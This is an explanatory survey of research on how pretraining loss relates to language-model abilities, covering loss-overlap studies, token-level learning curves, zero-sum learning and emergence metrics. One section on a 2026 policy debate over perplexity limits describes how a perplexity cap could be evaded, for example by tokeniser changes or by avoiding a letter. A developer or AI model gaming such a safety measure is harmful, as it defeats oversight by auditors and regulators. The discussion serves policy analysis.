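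The pooled correlations are less decisive than they look, because they mostly reflect the fact that scores rise and loss falls over three trillion tokens. If scores on a task are spread evenly from 10% to 70%, a correlation of −0.99 still leaves a typical scatter of about 2.4 points around the line, which could mask a constant two-point advantage for the larger model. It would be better to fit one curve to all the points and check whether the remaining differences depend on model size.

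### The check against LLaMA

Du and colleagues also looked for the pattern in models they had not trained. Meta's LLaMA models, which have 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters, were trained without Chinese documents and had a slightly different architecture. No intermediate checkpoints were available, so Du and colleagues read the losses and scores on six tasks off the graphs in Meta's paper. Most of the points from the four sizes fell on the same trend. The public Pythia models also supported the conclusion.

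The one exception was LLaMA-65B, which scored lower than smaller models at the same loss during roughly the first 10% of its training, while its loss was above 1.8. Du and colleagues suggest that Meta may have smoothed the published curves by averaging each value with earlier ones, which would distort the early points most.

That explanation works only if the smoothing affected the task scores more than the losses. Averaging with earlier values makes scores too low, because they rise during training, and losses too high, because they fall. An overstated loss would offset the low scores by making a model look better than its neighbours at that loss. Without the checkpoints, nobody can rule out a real size effect, which would put the larger model at a disadvantage.

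### Why equal loss need not mean equal ability

The overlap is surprising, because the loss is an average over all kinds of text and a task depends on very little of it. Du and colleagues write the probability that a model gives to a correct answer $y$ after a prompt $x$ as

$$p(y \mid x) = e^{-\ell(y \mid x)},$$

where $\ell(y \mid x)$ is the loss on that answer alone. Nothing in the mathematics ties $\ell$ to the average loss $L$.

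In a hypothetical test text, 1% of the tokens are like exam answers and the rest are ordinary prose. One model has a loss of 2.00 on both kinds. Another has a loss of 2.01 on the prose and 1.01 on the answers. Both average 2.00, but the first model gives a correct answer token a probability of 14% and the second gives it 36%. Two models of equal loss could differ this much if one used more of its capacity to predict the answers.

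The claim that loss fixes ability therefore rests on an empirical assumption that models of different sizes, when trained on the same text, split their improvement across kinds of text in about the same way. Different training text can easily break that pattern, since a model trained on more exam papers would be better at exam questions for the same average loss. It is less obvious why a difference in size would break it. However, Du and colleagues point out that if the training text contains nothing like the prompt, the loss on the answer depends on how well the model generalises, which may depend on size.

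### Larger models that do better at the same loss

Liu, Xie and colleagues reported such a dependence in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022). They used three datasets of artificial text, for which they could calculate the lowest possible loss. The datasets came one each from a randomly generated grammar, a chain of hidden states that each emit tokens, and an OPT model restricted to its 2,000 most frequent tokens. The models they trained had up to 730 million parameters and learned to fill in masked tokens, whereas OPT learned to predict the next token.

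Liu, Xie and colleagues trained models of different sizes until their losses were almost as low as possible, and therefore nearly identical. They then froze each model and trained a linear classifier, called a linear probe, on its internal representations. On the grammar data, for example, the probe had to identify the grammatical category at a certain place in a sentence. At the same loss, scaling up the model improved probe accuracy by 6.9 points on the grammar data, 4.5 on the hidden-state data and 2.0 on the OPT data.

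Factors other than size also separated loss from ability. Accuracy kept rising when training continued after the loss had levelled off. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model with 235 million parameters and an extra objective designed to spoil its performance on the tasks. Its loss was 3.206, against 3.204 for a normal model, but its accuracy on one grammar task was 83.1% instead of 89.9%. On a harder task it did worse than a normal model with 9 million parameters. When the researchers ran the probe on the true probabilities, which have the lowest possible loss, 3.196, accuracy on the first task was only 71.2%.

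Their explanation is the flatness of the loss around the final parameters. If a small random change to the parameters hardly affects the loss, the model sits in a flat region. For random changes of variance $\sigma^2$ in each parameter, the average increase in loss at a minimum is approximately

$$\Delta L \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}(H),$$

where $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its trace, $\mathrm{Tr}(H)$, adds up the curvature in every direction, so a small trace means a flat region. Among models of nearly equal loss on the grammar data, the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6 as the models grew and their accuracy rose. For the spoiled model it was 19.34, against 8.01 for its normal counterpart.

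Training can find flat regions because each batch is a random sample of text, which keeps the parameters jittering even at the lowest possible loss. Liu, Xie and colleagues prove that for simple gradient descent this jitter is strongest in the directions where the loss is most sharply curved, and that it slowly pushes the parameters towards flatter regions. A large network can reproduce any smaller one by copying parts of the smaller network, so the large network has a solution available that is at least as flat, and usually flatter.

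The link between flatness and ability has been proved only in a toy case. In a language of matched brackets, a network can fill in a missing bracket by counting the brackets, or by combining many random features that happen to give the right answers. The counting solution is the flattest, and it also carries over to a new task, measuring the imbalance in strings that break the rules. In the trained models, flatness and ability are only correlated, and all of these models learned from artificial text. The theorem covers plain gradient descent, whereas the experiments used AdamW, a more elaborate training algorithm.

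### Reconciling the results

Du and colleagues limit their claim to models with the same corpus, tokenisation and architecture. This excludes many counterexamples, including two cited in other papers. Xia and colleagues cite a comparison of models trained on different corpora in which lower perplexity did not mean better use of examples in the prompt, though the comparison covered only four tasks and a few checkpoints. Liu, Xie and colleagues cite work in which a narrow, deep network did better than a wide, shallow one with the same loss.

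These limits do not explain the results of Liu, Xie and colleagues, however, who also held the text and the architecture family constant. The more important differences are how close the models were to the loss floor and how the researchers tested them. At the floor, all models give the same probabilities for text of the kind they trained on, so they would have to tie on such text if scored by those probabilities, as Xia and colleagues scored theirs. The models' internal representations can still differ, and a linear probe measures those directly. Both results can therefore be correct, because loss can determine a base model's outputs without determining how easily further training can build on the model.

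This reconciliation is incomplete. Benchmark questions are seldom exactly like the training text, so models at the loss floor could still answer them differently. Liu, Xie and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that larger models made better use of examples in the prompt at similar perplexity, and prompting depends on a model's outputs. The two large overlap studies remain the most relevant evidence for ordinary pretraining, because their models learned from real text and were still improving. Neither study was precise enough to exclude an advantage of a few points for the larger models. Small and large models with equal perplexity also rate some passages differently, which is direct evidence that loss does not fully determine a model's predictions.

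### Normalised loss curves

Analysts can also rescale the curves so that they all end at the same point. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, Qiu and colleagues (2025) divided the compute used at each point by the run's total. For the loss, they subtracted the irreducible part and divided the remainder by its final value. When they trained each model on the compute-optimal number of tokens, the rescaled curves coincided. With a falling learning rate, the differences between model sizes were smaller than those between repeated runs of a single model.

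The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues gives a rough idea of why. In the cheapest run to any given loss, the parameter term ends at $0.28/0.34$, or about 0.82, of the data term, whatever the size of the model. After a fraction $x$ of the run, the loss above the floor, relative to its final value, is then

$$\frac{0.82 + x^{-0.28}}{1.82}.$$

The result does not depend on the model size $N$, so every model would have 1.50 times its final excess loss after a tenth of the run and 1.12 times halfway through. The formula leaves out the effect of the learning rate, so the real curves have a different shape, particularly near the end.

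OPT and Pythia do not meet the condition, because each suite's models were all trained on the same number of tokens. By the formula, OPT's 125M model is within 6% of its final excess loss halfway through training, while the 175B model is still 17% above its own. Their normalised curves would differ even if size had no effect on how models learn. In a suite with the right token counts, a curve that departs from the rest is a useful warning, because Qiu and colleagues found that the curves stopped coinciding when the training settings did not suit the model's size.

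Models whose curves coincide after this rescaling do not necessarily have equal abilities. Halfway through their runs, a 1B and a 30B model may be at the same point on the normalised graph but have very different actual losses and scores.

### Perplexity as a yardstick for AI developers

In late 2026, how well loss represents ability became a policy dispute between OpenAI and Anthropic. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's pretraining losses since GPT-3.5. Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should adopt perplexity as a shared metric for safety standards. He proposed common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*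 for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) covers 13 base models, all tested on the same held-out code from OpenAI's own software. The loss is about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing major results in mathematics. These losses are much lower than those on OPT's graphs, partly because code is more predictable than prose.

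*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to loss plotted against release date. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Plotting by date combines the effects of larger models, more text and better methods, so we can't tell from the bend which of them sped up.

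Part of the shape could also come from how loss is measured. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that the losses may not correct for a new tokeniser introduced with GPT-4o. If the new tokens held 5% more text on average, the loss per token of an unchanged model would rise by 5%, from 0.91 to about 0.96. This would cancel more than half of the improvement between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Reporting loss per byte would remove the problem.

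Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws, replied on December 4 with Anthropic's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it to set a limit. Loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good outputs. Developers can change the loss by altering the training mix or the test format. And a cap on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

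The figures below illustrate the first drawback. They come from Kaplan's post, as reproduced in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The last column is Anthropic's index of general capability.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but are 22 points apart on the index. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but also a lower index score. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, 3.5 to 3.7, have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

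This is strong evidence against using loss to rank finished products, but little evidence against the overlap that Xia and colleagues and Du and colleagues found, because they tested base models, before any reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are the pair in the table that comes closest to testing pretraining alone, since neither is an o-series reasoning model. The one with the lower loss does have the higher index, but two models with different later training are a poor test.

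Comparing companies is even harder because each measures loss on its own code. Kaplan therefore considers only the slopes comparable, and even a slope depends on how predictable the code is. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily create a shared test set. They are more worried about deliberate manipulation. For example, a very capable model could avoid the letter Z altogether, which would make its perplexity on any normal text infinite. They expect auditors to catch anything so crude, but subtler changes to the tokeniser or the training objective might be hard to classify as cheating. They still support a perplexity limit as part of a wider set of rules.

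Even if the companies shared a test set, equal losses would not mean equal abilities, because they would still train on different text. A developer that used more code would have a lower loss on code, but its model might not be better at anything else. According to Larsen and colleagues, Pachocki also concedes that nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach on OpenAI's code. If current models are approaching that limit, they are moving towards the conditions in which Liu, Xie and colleagues found that models with the same loss could differ by several points.

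## Following single words and passages instead of the average

A checkpoint's loss is an average over many thousands of tokens, and it can fall while the loss on some tokens stays the same or rises. Suppose that, between two checkpoints, the loss stays the same on 60 of every 100 tokens, falls by 0.2 on 30 and rises by 0.3 on 10. The decreases total 6 and the increases total 3, so the average falls by 0.03. On a graph this looks like slow, even progress, although no token's loss changed by 0.03.

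The average can also be smooth when single tokens change abruptly. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, trained a 1.5B model on 300 billion tokens and fitted an S-shaped curve to the loss of each validation token $i$ at step $t$:

$$\ell_i(t) \approx \ell_i^{\text{post}} + \Delta_i\left[1-\sigma\big(\lambda_i(t-\tau_i)\big)\right], \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

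The loss stays on a high plateau, drops by $\Delta_i$ around step $\tau_i$, and then stays near $\ell_i^{\text{post}}$. The constant $\lambda_i$ sets how steep the drop is. The drops had much the same shape and differed mainly in timing. Many came early and progressively fewer came late, and together they added up to the familiar power law. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern across model sizes when they trained 60 models of roughly 400 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens each.

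Each of these fits allows only one step, up or down, so it can't describe a token that gets worse and then recovers. Some tokens also improve without any clear step. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) compared per-token losses across the Pythia sizes and found both abrupt and gradual improvement. It suggests that tokens improve gradually when they benefit from several skills, each learned at a different scale. Tokens with a loss close to zero were by far the most common, but the average loss comes mostly from the harder tokens.

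### Sorting tokens by their trend

Xia and colleagues followed 102,350 single predictions through the OPT checkpoints. The predictions came from the first 2,048 tokens of 50 held-out Project Gutenberg texts. For a single token, the perplexity is 1 divided by the probability that the model gave it. The sorting procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a model and a starting point, such as 10% of the way through training, and record the token's perplexity at that checkpoint and all later ones.
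2. Divide every value by the first, so that each series starts at 1.
3. Fit a straight line to the series. With $j$ as the number of the starting checkpoint and $i$ as the number of a later one, the line is

$$\frac{\text{PPL}_i}{\text{PPL}_j} = \alpha + \beta\,(i-j).$$

4. If the slope $\beta$ differs from zero with $p<0.05$, class the token as upward (getting worse) or downward (still improving).
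5. If it does not, compare the first and last perplexities with the geometric mean of the series. If both are within 5% of it, class the token as stagnated.

For example, a token whose probability goes from 0.10 to 0.08, 0.07 and 0.05 has perplexities of 10, 12.5, 14.3 and 20. Dividing each by the first gives 1, 1.25, 1.43 and 2. The slope is 0.32 per checkpoint, with a $p$-value of about 0.03, so the token counts as upward. A token with probabilities of 0.50, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.50 counts as stagnated. A token whose probability goes from 0.10 to 0.30, 0.05 and 0.20 has no significant slope and starts too far from its mean, so it fits no class.

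About 40% of the tokens fit no class, because Xia and colleagues made the rules strict on purpose. After 10% of training, the average curve for these tokens shows a slight fall, rise and second fall in the three smallest models, and declines or stays flat in the others.

Xia and colleagues describe stagnated tokens as already learned because they are mostly prepositions, determiners, punctuation and the later pieces of split words. But the rule for identifying them requires only a flat trajectory, so a token stuck at a probability of 0.001 would also count as stagnated.

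The number of checkpoints also affects how tokens are classified. After 10% of training, the 175B model has 29 checkpoints and the 1.3B model has 15. For a trend of the same total size and the same noise, the test statistic is about a third larger in the 175B model, so more of its tokens will be classified as upward or downward. The shares in each class are therefore not strictly comparable across sizes. It is safer to select a set of tokens with one model and follow the same set through all the others, as Xia and colleagues did for their main results.

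In *Rho-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) continued training TinyLlama, a 1B model, on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web pages and sorted every one of about 320,000 test tokens by how its loss changed. The loss stayed low on 51% of them, fell on 26%, stayed high on 11% and rose on 12%. Some of the rises may be due to the switch from general text to mathematics, since OPT's data mix did not change in this way.

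### What small and large models share

As OPT models train, their predictions stagnate on more tokens and improve or worsen on fewer. Tokens that had stagnated in the 1.3B model after 10% of its training had generally stagnated in the larger models too, but tokens that had stagnated in the 175B model were still improving in the smaller ones.

Xia and colleagues selected tokens whose perplexity rose in the 1.3B model after 10% of training. In larger models, the perplexity of the same tokens rose and then fell. For tokens selected the same way with the 6.7B model, perplexity fell after the rise only in the 175B model. Tokens whose perplexity rose in the 175B model mostly kept improving in smaller models, with a rise only near the end of training in the 13B and 30B models.

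Xia and colleagues call this pattern double descent, a term for an error that falls, rises and falls again as a model grows or trains for longer. They suggest that the larger models first overfit to these tokens and later generalise better. But the tokens come from held-out text, so the models can't have memorised them. Overfitting could only mean that the models learned some pattern that doesn't apply to these tokens. Xia and colleagues give no concrete explanation and leave open whether the cause lies in the data, the training objective or the optimisation. They looked for common features in the tokens' parts of speech and positions but found none.

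When Xia and colleagues plotted these token groups against validation perplexity, the curves of different sizes mostly overlapped. The exception was the 1.3B model's curve for tokens selected because they worsened in its own run, which rose clearly while the larger models' curves rose and fell together. Selection could produce part of this gap. If some tokens worsened in the 1.3B run by chance, the selected group would include them, but other runs would not repeat the same chance effects. Selection can't explain why the larger models' perplexities rose as well.

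### Whether the rises would happen again

Chang, Tu and Bergen (2024) trained a 124M-parameter model five times to measure how much the learning curves of single tokens vary between runs (*Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*). Each run used new initial parameters and a new order of text. They recorded the predictions for one million unseen tokens at 222 checkpoints.

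A given token's curve had similar peaks and dips in all five runs. For the median token, the curve from a second run was closer to its curve from the first than 99.93% of other tokens' curves were. The text was in a different order in each run, so a rise can't be caused by the particular batch before it. Chang and colleagues infer that a model can learn some things only after it has learned others.

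A token's age of acquisition is the point in training where its smoothed loss curve, measured in bits, first gets halfway from chance to its lowest value. Its forgettability is the sum of all the rises along the curve. With 50,000 possible tokens, chance is 15.6 bits. If a token's loss falls from chance to 4 bits, rises to 7 and ends at 3, its forgettability is 3, and it counts as acquired when its loss first falls to 9.3 bits.

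Some tokens had both high forgettability and a very low final loss. In 92% of the 269 most extreme cases, the loss suddenly rose by more than 2.5 bits, which cuts the token's probability to less than a fifth, and later recovered. So even in a 124M model, the loss on a token can rise and then fall again. In the OPT results, larger models differ from smaller ones by recovering on tokens where a smaller model does not, at least within its training run.

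Part of speech had only a small effect on forgettability in the five runs, which may explain why Xia and colleagues found no pattern in parts of speech. Tokens were more forgettable if they were rare or if the four preceding tokens made them unlikely. Token frequency accounted for about 8% of the variation in forgettability and the four-token context for another 15%, which leaves most of it unexplained.

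Chang and colleagues point out that the loss on a token can rise without the model getting worse. Suppose a test text contains the sentence "She poured the milk into the piano." Once a model has learned what people usually pour milk into, it will give "piano" a lower probability, so the loss on that token rises even though the model's predictions for text in general improve.

In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) tested whether models forget a passage they have trained on. They put a 194-token passage into one batch, at step 200 of 9,536, and compared otherwise identical 124M models that had or had not seen it. Fifty steps later, the models that had seen the passage had a lower loss on it, by 0.039 for one of the two passages tested and 0.044 for the other. By the end of training there was no detectable difference. For the second passage this is weak evidence of forgetting, because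 the final test could reliably detect only a difference of at least 0.079, which is larger than the original gain.

### A reversal with a known mechanism

In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) traced one early reversal in performance to parts of the network. They used sentences such as "After Anna and Paul left the office, Paul sent a letter to", which should continue with "Anna", and measured how often Pythia models gave the correct name a higher probability than the repeated one. In the 160M model, this share fell to 32% at step 2,000, below the 50% expected from guessing, and later rose to nearly 100%. Meanwhile, the loss on a fixed sample of ordinary text fell from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000. The dip also occurred in the 410M and 1B models, and in nine other 160M runs with different seeds or data orders.

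The cause involves attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions in a text to later ones. Early in training, some heads raise the probability of the repeated name by copying it from its first mention. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced the output of these heads with an average taken from other prompts, the balance shifted towards the correct name at all three sizes. The head that most reduces the repeated name's probability in the finished model develops later. At the low point in the 160M model, it directed less than 1% of its attention to the repeated mention. Putting its final parameters into the early checkpoint produced 35% to 68% of the improvement reached by the end of training.

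This account of one reversal is convincing, but it concerns the balance between two names rather than the loss on the correct one. At the low point in the 160M model, the repeated name had an average probability of 2.4% and the correct name 1.2%, but the correct name's probability may have been rising all along. The dip also occurs within roughly the first 6 billion tokens of Pythia's training, while the OPT analysis starts at about 30 billion. The double descent in OPT could still have a similar cause, with one computation developing before another that corrects it.

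### Text that small models prefer

Larger models give human-written text a higher probability on average. Xia and colleagues wanted to know what text gets a higher probability from small models than from large ones.

The first two attempts to find text to which larger models give a lower probability failed. The first replaced between 20% and 100% of the tokens in film and television subtitles with random ones. Larger models still had lower perplexity, even on completely random sequences, probably because they adapt better to whatever text the context contains. Deleting, inserting and repeating tokens gave the same trend. The second attempt used wrong answers to the 74 multiple-choice tasks, but larger models gave a higher probability to wrong answers as well as right ones.

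The third attempt generated the text from the models themselves. At each position, Xia and colleagues subtracted the 30B model's probabilities from the 125M model's, removed the negative values, and rescaled the rest to add up to 1:

$$p(x) = \frac{\max\big(p_s(x)-p_l(x),\,0\big)}{\sum_{y}\max\big(p_s(y)-p_l(y),\,0\big)},$$

where $p_s$ is the small model's distribution and $p_l$ the large model's. Suppose that the text so far is "Luckily, the traffic wasn't too" and that the vocabulary has only three tokens.

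| Next token | 125M model | 30B model | Difference | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bad | 0.50 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0 |
| good | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| long | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Both models give "bad" the highest probability of any continuation, but the procedure never selects it, because the large model gives it a higher probability than the small model does. The procedure selects "good" four times out of five, which produces a grammatical sentence that makes little sense.

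Subtracting the two models' probabilities rarely selects tokens to which both assign very low probabilities, but dividing them can. A token with probabilities of 0.001 and 0.0001 has a ratio of 10, higher than any in the table, but a difference of only 0.0009.

Xia and colleagues started from the first five tokens of real documents and generated 50 more. The resulting passages were mostly fluent, but they contained odd shifts in meaning and had little connection to real situations. Perplexity on these passages rose with model size.

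This result is guaranteed for the 125M and 30B models, because the small model gives every generated token a higher probability than the large one does. The evidence therefore comes from the 1.3B, 6.7B and 13B models, which were not used to generate the passages but whose results were still ordered by size. Fully trained GPT-Neo models, an older EleutherAI family trained on different text, showed the same trend. Results were similar for passages of 100 and 500 tokens.

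As the 125M model trained, its perplexity on these passages fell and stayed low, while the 1.3B model's fell and then rose. Xia and colleagues conclude that all the models first improve on such text and that the larger ones later assign it lower probabilities. The early improvement is clearest in the 1.3B model. In the largest models, it may have ended before the first checkpoint.

The passages are also an exception to the rule that models with equal validation perplexity make similar predictions. On text generated by subtracting one model's distribution from the other's, in either direction, the predictions of models of different sizes differed even at equal validation perplexity. On text generated from one model alone or from the sum of the two distributions, their curves largely coincided. Because the procedure is designed to find disagreements, the results don't show how often they occur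 in ordinary text.

### Hidden breakthroughs

Xia and colleagues saw no sudden changes in the groups of tokens they followed, but each of their curves averages over many tokens, and even a single token's loss is a sum of several effects. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, therefore split each token's loss by the direction in which the parameters moved.

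Their method, POLCA, first collects the directions in which the loss curves most sharply, using checkpoints from throughout training. It then estimates how much each direction contributed to the change in a token's loss. To a first approximation, the contribution of direction $b$ between two checkpoints is

$$\langle b, \nabla \ell_i \rangle \,\langle b, \Delta\theta \rangle,$$

the slope of the token's loss in that direction multiplied by the distance the parameters moved along it. The full method adds a correction for curvature. If the slope is −5 and the parameters move by 0.02, the loss falls by 0.1. If the parameters also move by 0.05 in a second direction, where the slope is 2, the loss rises by 0.1. The token's total loss stays the same, although two things have changed. Finally, POLCA groups tokens whose curves along a given direction have similar shapes.

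Kangaslahti and colleagues tested this on a model with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Some digits of a sum require carrying a 1 from the column to the right. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but not the carries. In the best group, only 51% of the tokens involved a carry. With POLCA, the best group reached 97%, but POLCA forms groups separately for each direction, so it has more chances to produce a good group by luck. A simpler method that splits the loss by individual parameters reached 79%.

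They also looked for breakthroughs after step 1,000, when the average loss was already flat. POLCA found them in 35.5% of its groups, while grouping by ordinary loss found none. This count is less convincing than the carry result because the formula dates a breakthrough by the sharpest bend in a curve, and every curve has one, however slight.

In a 40M model trained on English Wikipedia, the groups often matched grammatical constructions. One group contained the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. For another direction, one group contained noun phrases that restate a preceding noun, like "the capital" in "Paris, the capital", and a second contained similar-looking phrases, such as items in a list. When the loss attributed to that direction fell for one of these two groups, it rose for the other, usually by less.

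Both models are tiny, and the method needs very frequent checkpoints and curvature calculations that take a lot of compute. Kangaslahti and colleagues did not compare model sizes, so their experiments don't show whether larger models go through the same hidden breakthroughs.

### Loss deceleration and zero-sum learning

Opposed movements of this kind could also slow the average. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, trained models of 14 million to 472 million parameters and added two models from the first OLMo release. With logarithmic axes, each loss curve consists of two nearly straight parts, a steep one and a much flatter one, with a bend after a few thousand steps. They call the bend loss deceleration. After it, the loss at step $T$ is roughly

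$$L_T \approx L_d\left(\frac{t_d}{T}\right)^{r_d},$$

where $t_d$ is the step of the bend, $L_d$ the loss there, and $r_d$ the rate of improvement afterwards. The table lists some of the fitted values, and the last column converts the rate into a more familiar form.

| Model | Loss at the bend | Step of the bend | Rate $r_d$ | Fall in loss per doubling of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 4.05 | 5,900 | 0.013 | 0.9% |
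| 144M | 3.25 | 6,000 | 0.023 | 1.6% |
| 472M | 3.16 | 4,600 | 0.035 | 2.4% |
| OLMo 1B | 2.86 | 3,700 | 0.034 | 2.3% |
| OLMo 7B | 2.64 | 4,600 | 0.053 | 3.6% |

Mircea and colleagues attribute the bend to zero-sum learning, in which improvements on some tokens cancel against deteriorations on others. They measure the cancellation as

$$D = 1-\frac{\left|\sum_i \Delta\ell_i\right|}{\sum_i |\Delta\ell_i|},$$

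where $\Delta\ell_i$ is the change in the loss on token $i$ between two checkpoints. If all tokens improve, $D$ is 0. If gains and losses cancel completely, it is 1. In the example of 100 tokens at the start of this section, the changes add up to 9 in absolute size but only 3 on balance, so $D$ is 0.67.

The change in the average loss equals $M(1-D)$, where $M$ is the average absolute change per token and $D$ is the fraction of that change that cancels out across tokens. Progress can therefore slow because individual tokens change less or because their changes cancel more. Around the bend, $M$ fell from 0.75 to 0.5, which alone would cut progress by a factor of 1.5, and $D$ rose from 0.5 to 0.95, which alone would cut it by a factor of 10.

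The arithmetic shows that cancellation accounts for most of the slowdown, but not what causes the cancellation. Mircea and colleagues trace it to the gradients, which give the parameter changes that would reduce the loss on each token. After the bend, the gradients of different tokens point in largely opposite directions. However, this happens whenever training approaches a point where no small parameter change lowers the average loss, because the gradients there sum to zero by definition. Zero-sum learning may therefore be a sign that the easy gains have run out, rather than a separate fault that better training could remove.

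Work on time series suggests that progress does depend on agreement between gradients. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) compares models trained on time series after language pretraining with models trained on them from random parameters. In the pretrained models, the gradients of different examples agreed from the first step, and the loss fell immediately. In the randomly initialized models, the agreement stayed near zero until somewhere between steps 64 and 256, and the loss began to fall only then.

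Nishida and colleagues measured a related conflict in Pythia-1.4B by counting the training examples that pushed the parameters away from their final values. The share of such examples was 0–1% for most of the first 70,000 steps and reached 8–10% near the end. This rise comes far later than the bend in the loss curve, so the two reflect different things. Examples can conflict with one another while most of them still push the parameters towards their final values.

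### What size changes

In this account, a larger model has a lower loss when the slowdown begins and improves faster afterwards. The final losses of the 14M and 472M models differ by 1.08, and 0.89 of that difference is already present when the slowdown begins. The final losses of OLMo 1B and 7B differ by 0.37, of which 0.22 is present at that point, so the later rate of improvement accounts for a larger share of the difference than in the first pair.

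Mircea and colleagues found that most of the first advantage is in place by step 32, because larger models have larger gradients at the start of training. In their figures, the gap between the 14M and 472M models shrinks from 1.40 at step 32 to 0.96 by step 8,192 before it settles. The gap's early appearance does not prove that the first 32 steps cause the later difference.

The second advantage comes from less cancellation between tokens. Larger models have more parameters on which the tokens' gradients mostly agree, and Mircea and colleagues suggest that these leave more ways to improve some tokens without making others worse. Averaged over all parameters, though, the gradients in larger models are slightly more opposed.

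That would fit the OPT results, in which larger models recover on tokens where the 1.3B model keeps getting worse. Researchers could test the connection by sorting the tokens of one suite by trend and measuring the cancellation in the same checkpoints. If the explanation is right, cancellation between the worsening tokens and the rest should decline in the larger models around when those models begin to recover on the worsening tokens.

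## Deciding when a task has become solvable

To decide when a model learned a task, the analyst has to choose a score and an event to look for in the task's curve. Different choices can move that point in training by hundreds of billions of tokens.

For multiple-choice questions, accuracy is the usual score. It changes only when the model's top-ranked option changes, so a model can move towards the right answer for a long time without scoring any better. The average probability of the right option does register such movement. So does the Brier score, which averages the squared errors over $n$ questions with $C$ options each:

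$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{C}\left(y_{ij}-p_{ij}\right)^2.$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the probability that the model gives to option $j$ of question $i$, and $y_{ij}$ is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better. A model that gives the right option a probability of 0.4 and the others 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 scores 0.50 on that question, and a model that puts all its probability on a wrong option scores 2.

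A task's emergence time can reasonably be defined as the point where the model first scores above chance, where its score rises fastest, or where it becomes useful. Suppose a model scores 25%, 25%, 28%, 34%, 45%, 60% and 70% on a four-option test, at checkpoints every 200 billion tokens. It first scores above chance at 600 billion tokens and improves fastest between 1,000 and 1,200 billion. If 70% counts as useful, it becomes useful at 1,400 billion.

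When a model first counts as above chance also depends on the number of questions. At the chance score of 25%, the standard error is 0.4 points on the 14,042 MMLU questions that Du and colleagues used, and 1.2 points on their 1,346 questions from C-Eval, a Chinese examination test. With a threshold of two standard errors, a model must reach 25.7% on MMLU but 27.4% on C-Eval. False alarms also become more likely as the number of checkpoints grows. If the errors were independent, a model that only guesses would cross such a threshold once or twice in 70 checkpoints. Requiring the score to stay above the threshold for several checkpoints in a row removes most of these false alarms.

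### How a scoring rule can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many reported jumps come from the score and not from the model. Exact match is the clearest case. If a model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets a whole answer of $k$ tokens right with probability $p^k$. For ten tokens:

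| Accuracy per token | Tokens right out of ten, on average | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |

The improvement from 0.50 to 0.80 adds 11 points to the exact-match score, while the smaller improvement from 0.80 to 0.95 adds 49. An analyst who sees only the last column would conclude that the model learned the task near the end, although it had been improving all along.

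A small test set makes the flat part of the curve look flatter. A model with 0.1% accuracy will score zero on a 100-question test about 90% of the time. The analyst would need about 3,000 questions for a 95% chance of at least one correct answer.

This reasoning applies to a well-known jump cited in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025). On three-digit addition, a 6B model scored 1%, a 13B model 8% and a 175B model 80%. If the answers had three independent tokens, those scores would correspond to per-token accuracies of about 22%, 43% and 93%. The exact-match score then rises by 6 points per doubling of model size between 6B and 13B, and by 19 between 13B and 175B. Per-token accuracy rises by 19 points per doubling and then by 13, so it does not accelerate. The independence assumption is only rough for sums, since one missed carry can spoil several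 digits.

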